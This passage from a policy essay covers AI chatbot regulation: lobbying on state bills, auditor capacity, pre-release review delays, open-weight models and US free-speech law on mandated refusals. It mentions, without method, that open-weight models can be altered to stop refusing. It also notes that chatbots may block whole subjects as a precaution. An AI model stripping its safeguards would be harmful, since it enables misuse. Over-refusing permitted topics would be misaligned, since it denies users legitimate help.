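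Kahn accepts that large restaurant chains comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison fits chatbot apps better than frontier models, which cost so much to build that few companies would compete even without regulation.

### Rules weakened by the companies they bind

Google's work on state chatbot bills raises the opposite worry. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled a new Oregon law but had exceptions that helped AI companies. The bills limited who could sue, and some applied the rules for children only if the company knew that a user was a minor. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded products from Google and Meta.

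Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Transformer inferred from the similar wording that someone had coordinated the bills, but this does not prove that Google drafted them. The company did not respond to questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had simply been "consistent on what they want to see". He also objected that even the narrower rules on minors could force companies to collect more data about everyone, which would be a real loss of privacy.

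The exemption for chatbots inside other services could also have kept rivals out of the market. A start-up with a stand-alone app would have had to comply, while a large company with a similar chatbot in its search engine or social network might not have. A law can therefore be too lenient on the companies that shaped it and still burden their competitors.

OpenAI's position in California's debate is harder to classify because it has both opposed and proposed child safety rules. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, the company's lobbyists opposed a 2025 child safety bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored and Newsom vetoed. The two organisations then proposed competing ballot measures, which they merged in January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) called the merged measure the country's most comprehensive youth AI safety effort. The measure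 included independent annual audits, which the legislature had dropped from SB 243.

Other child safety and privacy groups disagreed. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI in March to withdraw the measure, arguing that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that critics saw the measure as a way to avoid stricter state rules. OpenAI did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

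The partners put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition and was its only funder as of April. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that some people involved had not known where the money came from. At least two organisations left when they found out. OpenAI had disclosed its role to the state in a campaign finance form, *Statement of Members* (2026), which lists the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI". But a small charity deciding whether to endorse child safety principles is unlikely to check campaign finance forms.

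OpenAI's money makes the coalition's support weaker evidence of what child safety groups want. It doesn't show that the coalition's policies were bad, and the partnership did not stop Common Sense Media's institute from rating ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October.

Lobbying can also weaken a law without anyone forming a new organisation. As lawmakers cut back California's SB 243 in 2025, the advocate Sacha Haworth told Governing, a magazine on state and local government, that they had made "a number of industry-led changes" and ignored her side's edits. Publishing who proposed each amendment would let voters judge such complaints.

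### Whether there are enough evaluators

A mandate also needs people who can do the tests. The number of companies making frontier models is manageable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, counted five to ten American firms that make such models, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If ten firms each released four models a year, there would be 40 to test. SecureBio took 18 days from first access to its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra. At three weeks per model, a team could examine about 17 a year, so three teams could cover all 40 for one type of risk. The difficulty is finding people who understand both the models and a subject such as dangerous biology, and who don't depend on the developers for their income.

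Testers of companion apps would need less specialised skills, but there would have to be many more of them. If 2,000 apps each needed a week of a team's time every year, testing them all would take about 40 teams. Shared tests would reduce that number, because one organisation could run the same conversations on every app and send only the doubtful replies to clinicians.

Demand for auditors is about to rise. The six signatories of the White House accord are due to hire theirs by the end of 2026, and Adam's Law will require audits of companion chatbots in California. METR (2026), which itself evaluates AI models, reports that the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 starts in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. This gives audit firms an extra year to hire and train people. If audits became mandatory before there were enough auditors, large companies could outbid small ones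 for them, and some firms would offer quick, lenient audits to everyone else.

### The cost of waiting

Sacks warned in August that a regulator would "create long queues" of models waiting for approval. That depends on how fast the regulator works. If a company finishes a new version every four weeks, each review takes three, and the company works on the next version during the review, users get every version three weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow. If each review takes six weeks and the regulator handles one at a time, the company finishes 13 versions in a year and the regulator reviews fewer than nine. The newest version would then wait about half a year, unless the company skipped some versions.

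OpenAI's June blueprint would prevent such a queue by giving the government's testers a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that developers could release a model if the testers had not finished in time, and that the testers could not block a release in any case. The deadline would protect companies from slow officials, but models released when the testers were busiest would get the least scrutiny.

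The largest developers can afford to wait a few weeks. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently chose to delay the initial training of its next model by six weeks. A few months earlier, according to Kahn's newsletter, the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. A start-up with one product and no revenue would still have to pay its staff while it waited. Delays can also harm the public. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Kahn, citing the Financial Times, reported concerns that even brief delays in getting the best models could hurt British productivity and leave companies more exposed to cyberattacks.

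Delaying a safety fix can make a chatbot less safe. If a company finds that its chatbot has stopped offering crisis hotlines, users are better off getting the repair today than after a three-week review. A mandate could let companies release urgent safety fixes immediately and test them afterwards, and require a new test before release only when a product changes substantially. For everyday harms, a company could also release a new version to a small share of adult users first, but this would be a poor way to find out whether a model helps with biological weapons.

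Sacks also argued that China "will not adopt the same constraints". China's registration requirement already constrains domestic chatbots, but it does little to slow a Chinese company that publishes a model for download abroad.

### Why open-weight models are the hard case

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, so it can filter replies, close accounts and fix a guardrail for all users at once. The publisher of an open-weight model gives up that control. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the publisher's filters and system prompt, and can alter the model so it stops refusing requests. The publisher usually can't see what people do with their copies and can't recall them.

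A robustness test of an open-weight model therefore describes only the released version. A failure rate of 0.1% may be good news for a business that uses this version unchanged, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about someone who wants to remove the guardrails. To assess catastrophic misuse, the publisher would have to test what the model can do without them. OpenAI did something similar before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It deliberately created harmful versions and judged that even these stayed below the "high" capability level in its framework.

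Open-weight models also make thresholds based on training costs less effective. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at $100 million. Someone can download a model that cost far more than $100 million to train and remove its guardrails for a tiny fraction of that amount.

Yet open-weight models are among the best protections small companies have against the largest ones. Juniper's maker could build on one without paying OpenAI for each conversation or worrying that OpenAI might change the terms. Independent researchers can study one without risking their accounts. Amodei wrote in August that open models only partly solve the concentration of power in AI, because training and running them still takes computing power. But he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models". In the debate that followed, Sacks wrote that frontier AI was "too powerful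 to centralize". A mandate that made publishing weights impossible would harm competition in the way its critics fear.

### Publisher, host or app operator

Legislators can place duties at three points between an open-weight model and its users:

| Who has the duty | Example | What the duty can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publisher** | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Article 55 | Require tests before anyone can copy the model | Changes that others make later |
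| **Host** | SB 1047's rules for computing providers | Stop some dangerous versions from spreading or running | Copies on private computers |
| **App operator** | State chatbot laws | Require guardrails in the product that people use | People who run the model themselves |

CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers, while SB 1047 would also have covered computing providers and auditors. A duty on a model's publisher is most useful before release, when the publisher can still keep a dangerous model private. No publisher could meet a standard that made it liable for everything people later do with the model, and the careful ones would probably be the first to stop publishing.

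"Host" can mean a website that distributes models, such as Hugging Face, or a cloud company that rents out the computers to run them. A website could remove a model openly advertised as having no guardrails, and a cloud company could check the identity of its largest customers. Neither could reasonably test every model its customers upload. Requiring cloud companies to inspect what customers do would intrude on the privacy of many law-abiding businesses. A determined user could also move a copy of the model to another country.

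State chatbot laws mostly avoid the problem. IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* explains that they regulate the organisation that offers a chatbot to the public, whichever model it uses. If Juniper runs on an open-weight model, Juniper's maker has to make sure it responds properly to a user in despair. This is fair because the maker chose the model, knows who its users are and can add its own filters. The model's publisher could help by releasing its test results and recommended filters, so that small operators don't have to start from nothing.

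For everyday harms, a duty on the app operator can work about as well for open-weight models as for closed ones, except when people run a model privately. That exception matters most for catastrophic misuse, because an attacker has a strong reason to avoid an app that someone else monitors. A law could bar companies from publishing the weights of a model that proved too dangerous without its guardrails, but this would protect the public only until someone in another country published an equally capable model.

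## Free speech and who decides what chatbots refuse

A robustness test needs a list of answers that count as failures. If the law requires a chatbot to pass, the people who write that list gain power over what its users can read. They can use this power without banning any opinion, by marking some answers as failures.

Suppose a law requires a chatbot to answer 300 questions about public affairs and to fail no more than 5% of them. One chatbot fails six, or 2%, and passes. After an election, a new official reverses which answer counts as correct for 15 of the questions the chatbot had passed. The chatbot now fails 21, or 7%, and its maker has to change the answers or withdraw it. A cautious company might make the chatbot avoid those subjects.

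### Three requests compared

One way to judge a list is to imagine that your political opponents will write the next version. How much they would change depends on the subject:

| What the chatbot does | What nearly everyone would forbid | Where agreement ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Explains a nerve agent** | Usable instructions for making one | Medical effects, history, facts already in textbooks |
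| **Discusses suicide with a 15-year-old** | Urging the child to do it, or supplying a method | Novels, news reports, the debate on assisted dying |
| **Takes sides on a disputed political claim** | A wrong polling date, and little else | Almost everything |

A new government would hardly change the first entry, on weapons of mass destruction. American law already makes it a crime to teach someone to make such a weapon, intending that they use it for violence. Experts can disagree about how much detail is dangerous, but the disagreement isn't partisan.

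People agree that a chatbot should not encourage a child to commit suicide, but they disagree about whether it should refuse some other conversations on the subject. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled on the case of a man who had posed online as a nurse and urged people to kill themselves. The court upheld the state's ban on assisting suicide, even by words alone, but struck down its bans on advising and encouraging it. A state probably has more power to restrict such speech when the listener is a child. But a test that failed every reply mentioning suicide would also fail a chatbot for helping a pupil with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*.

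If officials decided which political claims chatbots must refuse to make, the list would change with the government. No official could give an answer that both parties would accept on whether a tax cut caused a boom or whether a protest slogan is hateful. So agreement that chatbots should refuse some requests doesn't justify giving the government a general power to decide which ones.

### Governments that grade political answers

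Critics of a mandate can point to China, where the same test counts subversive, separatist and pornographic content as failures. A democracy that tested for self-harm advice might use much the same method with a different list of unacceptable content.

American officials have also taken an interest in chatbots' politics. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that required agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In it he criticised diversity, equity and inclusion by name. The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested such answers might break consumer protection law.

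Neither step set a standard that chatbots offered to the public must meet. A government may choose what it buys, and a company can turn down the contract, although it may prefer to adjust one model for everyone rather than maintain two versions. The Missouri demand is more worrying, because a company can't decline to be investigated. Democrats have their own concerns, and in 2022 California's Democratic legislature passed a law that made social networks report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation.

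### Whether chatbot output is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, not private companies, so OpenAI can choose which topics its chatbots refuse to discuss. If the government set a legal standard for refusals, the amendment could apply, but a court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Sewell Setzer's mother brought against the maker of Character.AI. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She left open whether chatbot output is protected and let most of the case go ahead.

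The company had compared its chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court protects. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* explains that this failed because people speak to players through a game's characters, and Conway was not convinced that chatbots communicate with users in a similar way.

Some researchers would go further than Conway. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* cites a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who argued that a language model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. On this view, nobody is trying to communicate anything, so there is no speech to protect.

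In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman replied that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. He thought the company had given up some of its best arguments by relying on its users' rights instead of its own right to publish. Reason, a libertarian magazine, pointed out that Conway herself had cited Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers".

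The consequences of denying AI speech legal protection are a better argument for protecting it than any definition of speech. It would be odd to let officials rewrite a chatbot that summarises an encyclopedia they cannot censor. The free-speech organisation FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), stressed how widely people use AI to find information and communicate. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a defender of protection who warned that a government could otherwise require chatbots to recognise only two genders, or only marriages between people of the same race. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise prefers protecting AI speech to letting the government decide which outputs are allowed.

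Guardrails may have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than a chatbot's replies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as editorial decisions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether this would still hold if the company left those choices to an AI. But people at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rules on what their chatbots should refuse, so the rules are human choices even if the replies are not.

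No higher court ruled on the question in *Garcia*. EFF and CDT, two digital rights groups, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), but the parties later settled. In July 2026 Columbia Journalism Review found that courts had still given no definitive guidance. A suit over the shooting at Florida State University may provide the next answer. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow told a federal court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

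In August 2026 a federal judge in California declined to block a state law on personalised feeds for children. Meta, Google and TikTok had asked for the law to be paused, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reported that the judge considered such feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests and not free speech. A state could try the same argument about a chatbot that agrees with everything its user writes, but the comparison is weak because a chatbot writes new sentences rather than ranking existing posts.

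### Whether the rule depends on content

If chatbot output is speech, courts would next consider whether a rule on chatbots depends on what the words mean. A one-hour limit on use applies whatever the chat is about, while a rule against encouraging self-harm applies only to certain words. Courts usually subject the second kind of rule to "strict scrutiny", which few laws survive. The state must prove that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive measure would work.

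Some speech, such as child abuse imagery and incitement to immediate violence, falls outside First Amendment protection, but legislators can't add new categories as they please. A law requiring chatbots to refuse requests for nerve agent instructions would therefore probably face strict scrutiny too, though it would be more likely than most rules to survive. Preventing mass death is clearly a compelling reason, and milder measures, such as filters that users install themselves, are useless when the user is the attacker.

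Protecting children is also a compelling reason, but it doesn't justify every rule. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it applied a more lenient standard and upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. Lower courts have since divided over social media laws. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports that a judge blocked Nebraska's requirements for age checks and parental consent, but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's posts and messages. Techdirt, a technology blog that opposes such laws, reported the same month that a federal appeals court had sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors.

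### Whether risk reports compel speech

The First Amendment also protects the right not to speak, so a law that only made companies report on their risks, without dictating chatbots' answers, could still raise free speech problems. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this right to two state laws that required reports. Both rulings came early in the cases, when the judges only had to decide whether the challengers were likely to win.

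The first law required online businesses to write a report before offering children a new service or feature. They had to consider whether its design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, and plan how to reduce the risk before any child used it. Writing for the court in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) found that the reports forced companies to give opinions on a controversial subject and that the plans turned companies into censors for the state. The reports' confidentiality did not change the court's conclusion.

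Smith rejected California's argument that a company could assess the risk without deciding what was harmful. In the state's own example, a pupil researches eating disorders for school and then sees more material about them. Smith reasoned that the company can't judge whether that is a risk without deciding which of the material does harm. He also accepted the American Civil Liberties Union's warning that the duty would cover mental health resources, reporting on school shootings and teenagers' own posts about a death in the family. The state could instead have encouraged companies to offer voluntary filters, taught parents to use them, or relied on existing criminal law.

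The second law, AB 587, required large social networks to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to count the posts they flagged in each category. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day. California called this a transparency measure, but Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, asked "transparency into what?" A company that explains whether it treats posts about election fraud as misinformation is revealing a political opinion, even if its policies already state that opinion.

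Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, predicted that the first ruling would help to invalidate compulsory risk assessments for AI as well. The opinion itself does not go that far. Smith distinguished the blocked reports from a privacy rule that makes companies count the requests they receive to delete personal data, and wrote that compelling businesses to measure and disclose certain types of risk "might not create a problem". He objected to this law because it required businesses to report on children's exposure to disfavoured speech.

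A robustness test could fall on either side of that line. That a chatbot left out a crisis referral in 52 of 201 test conversations is a fact about a product, while an essay on whether the chatbot's conversations about sadness are bad for children is an opinion. A failure rate for "disinformation" is harder to classify because it looks like a fact, but the company must adopt somebody's definition of disinformation to calculate it.

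### The most exposed testing duties

Each of the five forms of duty can raise a small or a large constitutional problem, depending on what it covers:

| Duty | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| **Publication** | Failure counts from a described test | The company's views on hate speech or disinformation |
| **Duty to test** | Whether a model helps someone make a weapon | Whether a chatbot exposes children to "harmful" ideas |
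| **Outcome standard** | A limit on replies that urge a child to self-harm | A required score on political questions |
| **Pre-release approval** | A review confined to dangerous capabilities | A review of anything the chatbot might write |
| **Duty of care** | Missing age checks or reporting tools | The claim that an idea in a reply was harmful |

Pre-release approval of content is probably the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge, because American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before publication. An outcome standard is the next most vulnerable, since the state decides which answers pass. A duty to test is less vulnerable if officials name a physical harm and let the company choose how to measure it.

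A duty of care depends heavily on whether a court can separate a product's design from its content. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas in it. Goldman called this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. A missing age check is a matter of design, but he has a point about refusals, because a missing refusal can only be described by the words the chatbot should not have produced.

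California's Adam's Law could be challenged under *NetChoice* because it requires operators to assess and then reduce the risk of severe psychological harm to children, much like the duty that the court blocked. The state can answer that a chatbot maker is examining its own product, whereas a social network would have had to judge millions of strangers' posts. The law's list of 14 outputs is also far more specific than the phrase "potentially harmful". Few people would object to the entry on encouraging self-harm, but the one on claiming to be conscious is harder to defend because it involves a question that philosophers still dispute.

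Required messages could be challenged too. The trade group NetChoice sued New York on 13 November 2026 over mental health warnings that the state will require on social media. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, accused the state of using websites as its mouthpieces. California's warning labels face a similar suit, according to Bilyk (2026) in *No 1st Amend exception for CA*. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has already blocked a comparable measure in Colorado. Courts are more lenient when a state requires a business to make factual, uncontroversial statements about its services. A crisis hotline number might qualify more easily than a warning that a product damages mental health.

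xAI sued Minnesota in July 2026 over the state's new ban on "nudification", the use of software to undress people in photographs. Techdirt detested the software but thought the ban far too broad. According to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), the judge asked why the company had waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) reported that the judge ruled against xAI in September, citing the delay. Because the ruling was about delay, it gives little indication of whether such a ban would survive a free-speech challenge.

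### Narrow lists and companies' own rules

Supporters of a mandate can reduce the danger by keeping the list short. A legislature could confine required refusals to material that is already illegal or that nearly everyone condemns, and write the list into the statute so that an agency can't extend it. This protects political speech well, but it wouldn't cover a chatbot's failure to refer a user to crisis help. Lists also tend to grow. California added a sixth category, the distribution of controlled substances, to AB 587 after X sued over the first five.

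Another approach is to test whether a company's guardrails enforce its own published rules. If Juniper's maker promises that its companion chatbot never encourages self-harm, a tester can measure how often it does, and officials don't have to choose the rule. The law would then work much like the ban on deceptive advertising. The Ninth Circuit has left open whether a state can go further and order companies to enforce their policies. A lower court blocked such a duty in California's law on children's services, but Smith lifted that part of the injunction because the lower court had considered only the duty's effect on social networks.

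Companies could respond by promising less, and a company with no rule on self-harm would have nothing to test. The state could require companies to have a rule on each important subject, but for contested subjects this comes close to AB 587. It therefore makes sense to combine the two approaches, with a short compulsory list for the gravest harms and the company's own rules for the rest.

If a company promises that its chatbot is politically "unbiased", an official can claim to enforce that promise while deciding what counts as bias. Missouri's use of consumer law shows how this could happen. A legislature could prevent it by excluding political answers from official tests and leaving researchers and journalists to test them, since they can publish a poor score but can't impose a fine.

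Requiring a company to publish its over-refusal rate gives it a reason not to block whole subjects as a precaution. A legal maximum for refusals, however, would force the company to produce answers it would rather not give, and would need an official list of questions that deserve an answer. Requiring only publication largely avoids these problems but puts less pressure on the company.

### The power that companies already have

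Without a mandate, AI companies still decide what their chatbots refuse. OpenAI can change the rules for all of ChatGPT's users without a vote or a public hearing. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. If that is correct, a single edit changed the political content of replies to a very large audience.

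Unlike a government, a company can't fine or imprison anyone, and a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor or run an open-weight model. Competition protects users less if the few leading companies adopt similar rules, or if all of them want to please the same administration. A narrow statute at least lets voters read what chatbots must refuse, whereas an official who also awards contracts may influence a chatbot's answers through an unwritten request, without producing a law that anyone can challenge in court.

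A law could require each company to publish its rules on refusals and its full system prompt, and to announce changes, while letting the company decide what to include in them. AB 587 similarly required social networks to post their terms of service. A lower court declined to block that requirement, and X did not appeal.
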